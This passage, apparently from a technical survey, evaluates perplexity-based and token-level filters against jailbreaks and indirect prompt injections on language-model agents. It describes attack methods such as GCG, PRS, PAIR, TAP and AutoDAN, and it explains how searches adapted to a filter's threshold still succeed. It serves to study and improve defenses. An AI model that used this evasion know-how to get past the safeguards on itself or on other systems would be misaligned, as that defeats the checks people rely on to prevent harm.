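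Average perplexities can also mislead, as they do for HotpotQA. Its planted passages averaged slightly lower perplexity than its real ones (13.1 against 13.3), yet the AUROC for detecting planted passages by high perplexity was 0.760. A few real passages with very high perplexity probably raised the real average. For example, if four real passages score 8 and a fifth scores 40, their mean is 14.4, so a planted passage at 13 is below the mean but above four of the five.

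The choice of base model probably exaggerated the effect. Llama 2 also generated some of the planted documents, and a model tends to assign low perplexity to its own output. A different base model might assign the FiQA documents higher perplexity. But the filter's operator doesn't choose the attacker's model, and the more closely that model resembles the filter's, the lower the attack's perplexity will be.

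*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also finds that the perplexity of a whole document is ineffective for detecting poisoned documents. Its method instead splits each document into two chunks and compares their perplexities, on the theory that poisoned text is often less coherent and varies more from part to part. Two equally strange chunks would show little difference, so the method also checks the higher of the two perplexities. This test is sensible for documents that join an odd passage to a normal one, but it should help much less when one model has written the whole document in an even style.

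### Jailbreaks in public circulation

The August 2026 audit *Breaking the Assumptions* covers jailbreaks already circulating among users. The auditors assembled 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord servers and academic publications, and added some of their own. Typical prompts use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. The auditors ran them on six openly available models with between 14 and 35 billion parameters. Before inspecting the data, they wrote down how they expected each defense to fail, and predicted that the perplexity filter would detect almost none of the prompts at any threshold.

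The 3,000 records cover six models, 100 prompts and five thresholds. The perplexity rule flagged none of them, and the jailbreak succeeded in 346 (11.5%).

This is less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would provide. A prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four, and a fixed reference model gives a prompt the same perplexity whichever chatbot receives it. The finding is therefore that the filter flagged none of 100 prompts, which is still strong evidence. A filter that caught 3% of such prompts would have only about a 5% chance of missing all 100. The 346 successes also overlap, because the same prompt and model can be counted once per threshold. Judging by the success rates for individual models, about 260 of them came from IBM's Granite 4.1.

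A more serious problem is how the auditors chose the prompts. They set out to study semantic jailbreaks, which they define partly as having perplexity in the range of ordinary text. To the extent that they selected prompts to fit this definition, the filter was bound to miss them. The result is informative mainly because so many of the prompts came from public sources, where people had shared them for other reasons. It shows that such jailbreaks are easy to collect, but not what share of all circulating jailbreaks a filter would miss.

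The auditors call the result an inversion, meaning that attacks score at or below the level of benign text, but the absence of flags doesn't establish this. It shows only that the prompts scored below the lowest threshold, which would also be true if their perplexities were typical of ordinary text or somewhat above it. FiQA is better evidence that an inversion can happen, because there the researchers measured both attacks and benign text.

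#### The token-ratio rule

A separate token-ratio rule filtered another 803 records (26.8%), none of which exceeded the perplexity threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives little detail on what the ratio measures. Judging by the success rates, the rule was probably not even a partial success.

With no defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite with 56. Repeated over five thresholds, those 80 successful jailbreaks would become 400. With the filter, the two models had about 315, a drop of 85, or 21%. If the token-ratio rule blocked the 803 records and caused the entire drop, it stopped a smaller share of successful jailbreaks than of records overall, so blocking the same number at random would have done at least as well.

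Even that is generous, because chance evidently affected the results. The success rate on Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0% without the filter to 5% with it, even though a rule that can only block prompts can't make a model more compliant. The auditors also didn't measure how often the rule would block ordinary prompts, so the 803 filtered records are not evidence that it is a useful detector.

#### Deployment or design

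The auditors call the outcome a "deployment failure rather than a design failure" because Alon and Kamfonas built the filter to detect strings with unusual statistics and acknowledged that it failed on human-written prompts. The filter works for that purpose. The mistake is to install it as a general defense against jailbreaks, many of which fall outside that purpose.

The term "deployment failure" is fair to the filter's designers, but it could suggest that a better configuration would solve the problem. The auditors argue that it wouldn't, because no threshold would restore detection without discarding most benign traffic. Operators also can't control which kind of attack arrives. The auditors advise writing down what a defense assumes about attacks and testing that assumption before relying on the defense.

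The audit groups PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG as attacks that leave statistically unusual strings, but this grouping is doubtful because the perplexity figure it cites applies only to GCG. Shi and colleagues' filter caught none of the injections from TAP, a close relative of PAIR. The filter can therefore miss automated attacks as easily as human ones. Detection depends on whether the candidates come from ordinary language, regardless of whether a person or a program does the searching.

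Ordinary prompts can also have high perplexity. In its main benchmark, *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) matches ordinary prompts to attacks by perplexity, so that perplexity alone can't identify the attacks.

### Filters that look at content

A fluent prompt still has to convey what the attacker wants, and a detector that responds to meaning may recognize it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Findings of ACL 2026) tests this with 417 harmful requests, ten attacks and six safety filters. It concludes that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack tested. None of the six filters uses a perplexity threshold. The filters include OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025 that the researchers used to judge content.

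The results below are for Mistral-7B, one of the most vulnerable models in the study. AutoDAN here refers to the attack by Liu and colleagues. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a scenario, and AdvPrompter is a model trained to write readable suffixes. A case passes if the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer.

| Attack | Attack success, no filter | Passes OpenAI moderation | Passes Llama Guard | Passes o3 |
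|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| AdvPrompter | 46% | 31% | 6% | 1% |

These filters had an advantage because they used the model's answer, while a perplexity filter on prompts has only the input. But Llama Guard also did well on prompts alone, flagging 87% of TAP prompts, while the perplexity filter in the Gemini test flagged none of the TAP injections. The comparison is rough, because a jailbreak usually contains a recognizably harmful request, while an injection may ask for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email.

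The study's main conclusion about "at least one filter" counts PromptGuard, which flagged nearly every attack but also every benign prompt in the study's test of false alarms. Its flags therefore don't help an operator tell attacks from benign prompts. The conclusion still holds without PromptGuard, mostly because of o3 and Llama Guard, which had false alarm rates of 14% and 6%.

Those false-alarm rates come from benign prompts chosen to match the harmful ones by topic, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. The rates would be unacceptable on ordinary traffic, but Llama Guard raised far fewer false alarms on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions. Content filters raise false alarms on sensitive subjects, rather than on code or Finnish as perplexity filters do. Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per case, while o3 took 7.22 seconds and cost about one cent.

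Content filters also caught a search that uses random tokens. In the study, Llama Guard flagged essentially all prompts from an attack of the same type as PRS on Mistral-7B, presumably because the harmful request appears in plain words beside the suffix. A perplexity filter may therefore add little, even against gibberish, for a chatbot that already has a good content filter.

A perplexity filter has a clearer use where the text contains nothing harmful to recognize. *SCI-Defense* (2026) addresses product descriptions designed to manipulate a language model into ranking them higher. One part of the defense looks for manipulative persuasion, and another compares a description with its competitors to find exaggerated claims and an unusual density of search terms. An optimized string of near-gibberish contains no persuasion to detect, so the defense also applies Jain and colleagues' windowed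 perplexity filter, with the smallest version of GPT-2 as the base model. It uses the filter only to look for such strings, which is the use the evidence supports.

The high detection rates of content filters also come from fixed tests. In one small experiment in the ACL study, a TAP attempt counted as a success only if the model's answer got past OpenAI's moderation filter. With the filter, ordinary TAP succeeded on 28.4% of requests and the modified version on 88.3%, close to TAP's 97.6% without a filter. The modified search needed an average of 3.42 rounds instead of 2.03.

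## Tests in which the search must satisfy the filter

An attacker who knows about a defense can change the search to get past it, as in the TAP experiment with OpenAI's moderation filter. Two groups tried this against perplexity filters, with results that seem to conflict. In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that GCG could not both keep perplexity low and make the models comply. Boreiko and colleagues presented token searches at ICML 2025 that stayed within a perplexity limit and succeeded almost as often as without it.

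### Perplexity as a penalty

Jain and colleagues gave GCG a second aim by adding a perplexity term to the loss, the quantity that the search tries to minimize:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term is small when an agreeing answer is probable, and the second is small when the prompt is probable. A weight α of 0 gives the original attack, and a weight of 1 makes the search optimize only for fluency. This is the same kind of objective as the general formula for fluent searches given earlier, with a penalty λ of α/(1 − α) per nat. For example, an α of 0.1 gives a λ of 0.11, and an α of 0.6 gives a λ of 1.5.

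Jain and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 on 100 AdvBench requests. As the weight rose, the success rate quickly fell below that of the same requests with no suffix. At a weight of 0.1, nearly every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. They call 0.1 the largest weight before the attack becomes ineffective, though they note that success at that weight was already close to the no-attack level.

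Jain and colleagues blamed the optimizer for the attack's failure to get past the filter. An attack on an image classifier can change thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, which leaves room to satisfy a second objective. A text search has to swap whole tokens, and each swap can worsen both terms of the loss at once. Attackers who knew about detectors for adversarial images had broken them, so Jain and colleagues were surprised that the text filter withstood the attack. They left open whether better optimizers would change the result or whether filters really are stronger for text.

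Another of their experiments suggests that the failure was less complete than it looked. They kept the weight at 0.1 and varied the length of the string. At the best of three lengths, attacks succeeded 52% of the time on average and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% at the original length. They don't report how often a single attack did both. If the two outcomes were independent, changing the length while keeping the same optimizer would have raised the share of attacks that did both from about 5% to about 17%.

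### A filter made from token pairs

Boreiko and colleagues took the token-pair counts for their N-gram filter from web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. The probability of token *b* after token *a* is

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b) + 1}{C(a) + V}$$

where C(a,b) is the number of times *b* directly follows *a*, C(a) is the number of times *a* occurs, and V is the size of the vocabulary, which is 32,000 for Llama 2's tokenizer. The added 1 is called Laplace smoothing. Without it, a pair that never occurs in the data would have a probability of zero, and a single such pair would make the perplexity infinite.

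Suppose *a* occurs a billion times. If *b* follows it 50 million times, the probability is about one in 20 and the surprisal is 3.0 nats. If *b* never follows it, the probability is about one in a billion and the surprisal is 20.7 nats.

Each eight-token window contains seven pairs, so its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(x_i \mid x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The threshold of 38,276 allows an average of 10.55 nats per pair, or 73.9 nats for the whole window. Three unseen pairs like the one in the example use 62.2 nats and leave 11.7 for the other four, which is enough if those are fairly common. A fourth unseen pair puts the window over the limit. The threshold is also lenient because it exceeds 32,000, the perplexity every window would have under a model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability. The filter therefore flags only windows that are less likely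 under its table than under that uniform model.

Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold using ten million windows of text that they had kept out of the counts. They call the 99.9% pass rate the true positive rate because they treat ordinary text as the positive class. It corresponds to a false alarm rate of 0.1% in most detection work, which treats attacks as the positive class. They chose a window of eight tokens after checking 95 GCG suffixes, none of which passed at that setting. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse because many longer sequences in ordinary text never occur in the counted data.

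### Success under the constraint

An attacker who knows the filter's rule can make the search discard every candidate that the filter would flag and choose among the rest. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks in this way and ran them on 300 HarmBench requests against ten chat models. The table gives average success rates, with their earlier fixed test in the middle column. AutoDAN is the method by Liu and colleagues.

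| Attack | No filter | Filter, search unaware of it | Filter, search adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random token search) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 0.9% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

With the filter in place, the best attack succeeded 82% of the time in the adaptive test, compared with 16% in the fixed test and 89% with no filter. An operator who ran only the fixed test would therefore greatly overestimate the filter's protection. Token search gained the most from adaptation because its prompts had been furthest over the filter's limit. PAIR had almost nothing to gain because nearly all its prompts already passed.

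The average drop for PRS was small, but it varied widely across the ten models. On Llama 2 7B, the attack's success fell from 82% to 63%, while on Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 97% to 96%. Three models account for three-quarters of the total drop. Boreiko and colleagues observe that even the unconstrained attack on Llama 3.1 used fairly common token pairs, so the filter weakened it less. They suspect that Meta trained the model to resist gibberish, which would have pushed the search toward more natural strings even without a filter.

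The ranking of attacks is less reliable than the comparison of attacks with and without the filter. PRS uses a fluent template, so its lead doesn't show what token search can do alone. GCG has no template, so it is a fairer test of token search. Under the constraint, it beat PAIR on nine of the ten models but AutoDAN on only six.

PAIR may also have been weaker in this test than it could have been. Its prompts came from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, and a current model would probably write better ones. In the study of content filters discussed earlier, PAIR succeeded on 94% of requests against Mistral-7B. Its average of 13% in this test is lower partly because the target models were harder to attack and Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a protective system prompt.

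All ten targets were open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The attacker was limited to one message and had full access to the model, although only GCG needed that access. On 2,000 answers that two of the researchers had labeled by hand, the automated judge missed 18% of the harmful answers and wrongly counted 4% of the others as harmful. Several success rates for PAIR and BEAST on individual models are no higher than 4%, so they may include few real jailbreaks or none. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because PRS scored 98% on one model, which would be very unlikely if the judge missed 18% of every attack's successes.

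### Why the two results differ

Jain and colleagues blamed their result on weak optimizers, and PRS was a much stronger search than anything they had. But optimizer strength can't be the full explanation, because GCG also worked under the constraint in the later study, where its success on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna fell only from 70% to 60%. Jain and colleagues had used the same algorithm, with a smaller Vicuna as one of their targets.

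One difference is that Jain and colleagues used a penalty and Boreiko and colleagues used a limit. Suppose that a filter allows an average of 8.5 nats per token and the search is choosing between two strings:

| String | Target loss | Average surprisal (nats) | Combined loss, α = 0.1 | Combined loss, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| B | 1.5 | 5 | 1.85 | 2.55 |

Both strings pass the filter, and A is the better attack. A search with a limit picks A. A search with a penalty picks A at a weight of 0.1 but B at 0.3, giving up effectiveness for more fluency than the filter requires. A weight that is too low can leave the search with strings that don't pass. There may be no single weight that suits every request, whereas a limit requires exactly as much fluency as the filter does.

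Boreiko and colleagues' later searches also had a much easier condition to meet, because their filter passed 99.9% of ordinary prompts, while those of Jain and colleagues passed 91% to 94%. Their filter's base model was also cruder. It was a table of token pairs, which uses only the previous token to score the next one, so a string can satisfy it without making sense as a sentence. Boreiko and colleagues also attacked one model at a time, while Jain and colleagues optimized each string on two models at once.

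Neither study varied these factors one by one, so their relative importance is uncertain. But Boreiko and colleagues tested the base model and the threshold in smaller experiments.

### What the filter costs the attacker

A test of different base models for the filter used PRS on Llama 2 7B with the first 50 HarmBench requests. One version of the search had to satisfy the pair table, and the other had to satisfy a windowed filter that used Llama 2's own probabilities and a threshold of 5,000. Both filters passed 99.9% of ordinary text.

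| Filter | Success rate | Median computation (operations) | Relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Token pairs | 62% | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 |
| Llama 2's own perplexity, windowed | 62% | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 |

All the prompts found under the windowed Llama 2 filter also passed a whole-prompt filter with a threshold of 15,900, so adding that filter would have given no further protection. Jain and colleagues had also filtered by the protected model's own perplexity, so the use of a neural base model does not by itself explain why their adaptive attack failed.

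The extra computation comes from checking candidates. The pair table needs only a lookup, while the other filter needs a run of the language model. Boreiko and colleagues' formula counts two operations per parameter for each token. By this formula, the unfiltered search takes as much computation as processing about 2.5 million tokens with Llama 2 7B. The equivalent is about 3.8 million tokens for the search with the pair table and about 17 million for the search with the other filter.

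The comparison has two limitations. The matching rates of 62% each represent 31 successes in 50 requests, so the true rates could easily differ by ten points or more. To save computation, Boreiko and colleagues also limited the search against Llama 2's own perplexity to 10,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in the main experiment. A longer search might have succeeded more often, but it would have taken more computation.

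The two groups would interpret the sevenfold increase differently. Boreiko and colleagues say that this kind of filter creates a false sense of security, because successful prompts take more compute to find but are no rarer. They prefer the pair table partly because researchers have enough compute to test against it properly. Jain and colleagues argue that text attacks already take so much compute that a defense which greatly increases the amount is worth having. The sevenfold increase helps against an attacker who needs a new string for every request, but it matters much less if one successful string can be shared or reused.

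On this evidence, a filter with a lenient threshold increases the computation token search needs but does less to stop it from succeeding, at least on most of the models tested. Llama 2 7B is a partial exception, since its success rate dropped by 28 points within the search budget.

### Stricter thresholds

Boreiko and colleagues also tightened the pair filter until it passed only 95% of ordinary text. PRS then succeeded on at most about 25% of the same 50 requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with about 62% at the original threshold. The stronger search therefore also lost most of its success when the filter was about as strict as those of Jain and colleagues, which makes the two studies' results much more similar.

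The tight limit produces fifty times as many false alarms, flagging one in 20 ordinary texts instead of one in 1,000. A failed attack also doesn't show that no string can pass the filter. The 25% comes from one search, and Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a better one might do more under the tight limit.

Boreiko and colleagues then took strings that PRS and GCG had found on Llama 2 7B at each threshold and tried them on larger models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Success stayed high on most of the targets even with strings found under the strict thresholds, though it was lowest on the largest Llama 3.1 model. The strict filter had made strings harder to find on Llama 2 7B, and the paper concludes that providers could make their models significantly safer by controlling perplexity. The transfer result is evidence against that conclusion, because the search had selected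 those strings to pass the filter. All the targets date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

### Gibberish that passes

In the adaptive tests, the perplexity filter missed gibberish. The usual summary of this research, that such filters catch gibberish and miss fluent text, therefore describes only the fixed tests well. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives largely the same summary.

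The adapted PRS strings for Llama 2 7B had a median pair perplexity of 36,045, just under the limit of 38,276 and far below the roughly 12 million of the unconstrained strings. The example that Boreiko and colleagues print consists largely of common English words in no grammatical order. Llama 2 still assigned the adapted strings extremely low probability. Their median windowed perplexity under the model fell from 784,487 to 56,338, which is still more than 11 times the threshold of 5,000 that Boreiko and colleagues used for their Llama 2 filter.

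A filter that used Llama 2 would therefore have caught most of the strings adapted to the pair table. An operator could benefit from filtering with a second base model that the attacker doesn't know about, or with several models at once. The separate experiment with Llama 2's perplexity suggests that the attacker could respond by adding the second filter to the search's constraints, but each added filter makes the search require more computation.

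The adapted strings also show that a low score does not reliably indicate normal text. The search stopped just inside the threshold because the filter required nothing more, so the strings were almost as far from ordinary writing as the filter allowed. A pass or fail result did not reveal this. The same problem would arise for drift if a developer penalized improbable outputs during training and then used the same likelihood score to check the trained model. If the score were not used in training or selection, the fixed tests would be the closer comparison, since nothing would have pushed the outputs toward the passing side of the threshold.

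### Adaptive injections against agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The attacker puts instructions in something a tool returns, for example a product review. The attack succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action, such as sending a user's private data to the attacker, so the result depends less on a judge's opinion than in jailbreak tests.

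The perplexity filter used the agent's own model. Zhan and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any tool response that contained a plain injection, so it flagged none of the plain injections. They then added two kinds of strings, those GCG produced without regard to the filter and readable ones produced by the AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues.

| Injection | Success, Vicuna agent | Success, Llama 3 agent |
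|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no filter | 56% | 9% |
| With a GCG string, filter on | 24% | 22% |
| With a readable string, filter on | 76% | 61% |

The filter flagged 65% of the injections with GCG strings and 1% of the injections with readable strings. On the Vicuna agent, adding a GCG string hurt the attacker, because the plain instruction worked more often and never triggered the filter. An attacker who took the filter into account did better than one who used either the GCG string or the plain instruction.

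The filter's 65% is well below the near-perfect rates in the jailbreak tests. One likely reason is that the ordinary text in a tool response dilutes the adversarial text. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, so their results don't show whether a stricter threshold would have caused too many. They also ran only 100 cases, on two small models, and gave the attacker full access to both the agent and the defense.

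In this experiment, readable text passed the filter, whereas Boreiko and colleagues passed it with strings that remained mostly nonsense. An attacker can therefore get past a perplexity limit with either kind of text, whichever is easier for the task. Zhan and colleagues found that Liu and colleagues' genetic AutoDAN adapted poorly to prompt injections, and they attribute this to the much longer context.

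Like the likelihood detectors, a classifier trained to recognize injections failed against adapted attacks. It caught 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama 3 agent. Adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defenses. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations of defenses, but they suggest that using several detectors together might work better.

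These results affect how far the fixed tests can be trusted. For their Gemini 2.0 comparison, Shi and colleagues optimized the injections against the undefended model, and they label those results non-adaptive. Even the filter's partial success against beam search might shrink if the search had to find prompts that pass the filter. Newer detectors that track how the model's uncertainty changes within a prompt need the same kind of test. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* acknowledges that attackers may look for suffixes that keep those changes small.

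## Detectors that follow a prompt token by token

A fluent attack can have ordinary perplexity for two reasons. All its tokens may be about as predictable as usual, in which case their probabilities don't reveal the attack. Or it may contain a long stretch of slightly unusual tokens, offset by very predictable text elsewhere. Perplexity averages over the whole prompt and so can't distinguish these cases, which is why several research groups have built detectors that track where the unusual tokens occur.

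### Labeling tokens by their neighbors

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label each token as normal or adversarial. They assume that normal tokens follow the base model's probabilities and that adversarial tokens come at random from all printable tokens. If there are 50,000 printable tokens, a random one has a surprisal *u* of 10.8 nats. With c = 1 for an adversarial token and c = 0 for a normal one, the method chooses the labels that minimize

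$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i\,(u+\mu)\Big] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|$$

The penalty for a normal label is the token's surprisal, and the penalty for an adversarial label is u + μ. Each change of label between adjacent tokens adds a penalty of λ. By default λ is 20 and μ is −1, so the penalty for an adversarial label is 9.8 nats in this example.

Labeling a single strange token in the middle of a sentence as adversarial requires two label changes, for a penalty of 40 nats. The method would do this only if the token's surprisal were above 49.8 nats, which practically never happens. A suffix at the end of a prompt requires only one change, for a penalty of 20 nats. If the suffix has 20 tokens averaging 12 nats each, the adversarial label saves 44 nats before the penalty, so the method marks the whole suffix. Ordinary text before the suffix doesn't affect this calculation,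 so dilution isn't a problem.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 harmful requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without, using the smallest GPT-2 as the base model. The method classified all 214 prompts correctly. It found 98% of the suffix tokens, and 89% of the tokens it labeled adversarial were part of a suffix. But the prompts without suffixes were short English requests from the same source as the attacks, so the false alarm rate on code and other languages is unknown.

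The method can't detect fluent attacks. If the tokens of a fluent suffix average 4 nats, each one favors the normal label by 5.8 nats on average, and a longer suffix favors it even more. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes adversarial prompts have high perplexity and might need revision if attackers generate prompts differently.

### Surprisal minus entropy

Another approach is to compare a token's surprisal with how uncertain the model was before seeing it. Entropy measures this uncertainty. At position *i* it is

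$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \ln p(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. This is the surprisal that the model expects on average from the next token.

Suppose that after "Thank you very" a model gives "much" a probability of 0.99 and "kindly" 0.01. After "My neighbor's name is" it gives each of 100 names a probability of 0.01. The text continues with "kindly" in one case and "Walter" in the other:

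| Next token | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Surprisal minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| kindly | 4.61 | 0.06 | 4.55 |
| Walter | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

The model assigns "Walter" and "kindly" the same low probability, but only "kindly" departs from its prediction, since any other name would have been as improbable as "Walter".

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this difference, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, as a detection score. The post applies it to GCG prompts with GPT-2 as the base model. After this division, surprisal was typically about 0.4 in the requests and 0.9 in the suffixes, while entropy was about 0.6 in both. The difference was about −0.2 in the requests and 0.5 in the suffixes. Since entropy hardly changed, most of the separation came from surprisal. The post gives no detection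 or false alarm rates.

The score would probably detect few fluent attacks written by a language model. When a model samples a token from its own probabilities, the expected surprisal equals the entropy, so the difference between the two averages zero. An attack written by a model similar to the base model should therefore score about the same as normal text.

### Accumulating a small rise

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, which Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues presented at ICML 2026, looks for a lasting change in entropy within a prompt. They observed that entropy is similar in the system prompt and in users' requests, harmful or not, but often rises and stays higher once an optimized suffix begins. One possible reason is that more tokens are plausible where entropy is high, which makes it easier to optimize the suffix while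 keeping it fluent.

The detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, which is the same for every user of an application. It computes the median entropy of the system prompt's tokens and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that median. Multiplying the deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. For example, if the system prompt had entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, the median would be 2 and the median absolute deviation 1. The 9 would have no more influence than a 4. Each token of the user's message then gets a standardized value:

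$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{median absolute deviation}}$$

In the example, a user token with an entropy of 5 has a Z of about 2.

The detector adds up these values with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The sum W rises while entropy is above the baseline and falls while it is below, but never goes under zero. The detector subtracts a constant *k*, called the slack, at every token so that small fluctuations don't build up, though the main experiments set it to zero. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold *h*, and estimates that the suffix began just after the last token at which W was zero.

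Here are two invented series of seven tokens, with k = 0 and h = 5:

| Token | Z, single spike | W, single spike | Z, sustained rise | W, sustained rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

Both series have an average Z of 0.17, so a detector using the average could not tell them apart. One using the highest value would pick the spike. CUSUM raises an alarm only for the sustained rise, at token 7, and estimates that the rise began at token 4.

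A real alarm takes much longer to build up. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's plotted examples for Llama 2 7B, the threshold is 43.9. Reaching it takes 44 tokens averaging one unit above the baseline, or 22 averaging two.

### A benchmark with matched perplexity

For each of six chat models, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts. Each attack is a harmful request with an optimized suffix. Of the attacks, 312 come from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST, and 200 each from GCG, Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, and a version of Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN. The ordinary prompts come from TyDiQA, a multilingual set of questions, and OpenOrca, a collection of instructions.

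They sampled the ordinary prompts so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of three fluent attacks (AdvPrompter, BEAST and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN). This made whole-prompt perplexity nearly useless by design, so its AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 does not show how well it would perform on ordinary traffic. The benchmark tests whether token probabilities can still help distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts when their overall perplexities are matched.

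The results also use the F1 score, which weights missed attacks and false alarms equally:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

On this benchmark, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.67, and whole-prompt perplexity scored the same on all six models. The windowed filter in the table uses the best of five window lengths, from 1 to 20 tokens.

| Model | Whole-prompt AUROC | Windowed F1 | Change-point F1 | Windowed AUROC | Change-point AUROC |
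|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The advantage over windows is clearest on the Llama models. On the other four models, it is smaller than the standard deviation of the detector's F1 across the five parts of the data. On Qwen2.5 7B, the best window was a single token, so the highest surprisal of any token in the prompt was enough to rank attacks above ordinary prompts 91% of the time.

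Alshaalan and Rodrigues also report what share of the flagged prompts were ordinary. Combined with the F1 scores, this implies that on Llama 2 7B the change-point detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of ordinary prompts, while the best windowed filter caught about 83% and flagged about 42%. The change-point detector's main advantage was therefore fewer false alarms. Even 22% would be far too high for a filter that refuses prompts, although these ordinary prompts were harder than normal traffic.

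The change-point detector did better than the windowed filter when ordinary prompts had higher perplexity than the attacks. With the target perplexities tripled, its average F1 over the six models was 0.82, against 0.74 for windows, compared with 0.81 and 0.77 on the original benchmark. In a smaller study with the same tripling on Llama 2 7B, a 15-token window flagged 99% of ordinary prompts at the threshold that gave its best F1, while the change-point detector flagged 18%. That study left out Finnish and Swahili because of how the tokenizer handles them, so it didn't test the detector on Finnish, the language with the most false alarms in Boreiko and colleagues' test.

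When the detector flagged an attack on Llama 2 7B, the alarm always came inside the suffix. This is partly because the threshold was high. A 20-token request would have to average 2.2 units above the baseline to set off an alarm before the suffix began. The test also records only where the alarm occurred, which is less demanding than checking the estimated starting point.

### Accumulated surprisal

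The most informative result for likelihood detection comes from an experiment that varied both the measurement and the way of combining it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran CUSUM on surprisal as well as entropy, and compared it with taking the highest value of any single token. These are the results on Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Surprisal, F1 / AUROC | Entropy, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |
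| Highest single token | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |

Surprisal did better than entropy with both methods, and CUSUM added more than 0.1 to the F1 score of each. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say they use entropy in the rest of the paper because the system prompt provides a baseline for it. This reason is puzzling, since the model's probabilities also give the surprisal of every token in the system prompt.

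Perplexity is calculated from the same surprisals as the accumulated score, but the whole-prompt average had an AUROC of 0.46 on these prompts, compared with 0.918 for the accumulated score. Much of the filter's failure on this benchmark therefore came from averaging, since the token probabilities still differed usefully between attacks and ordinary prompts.

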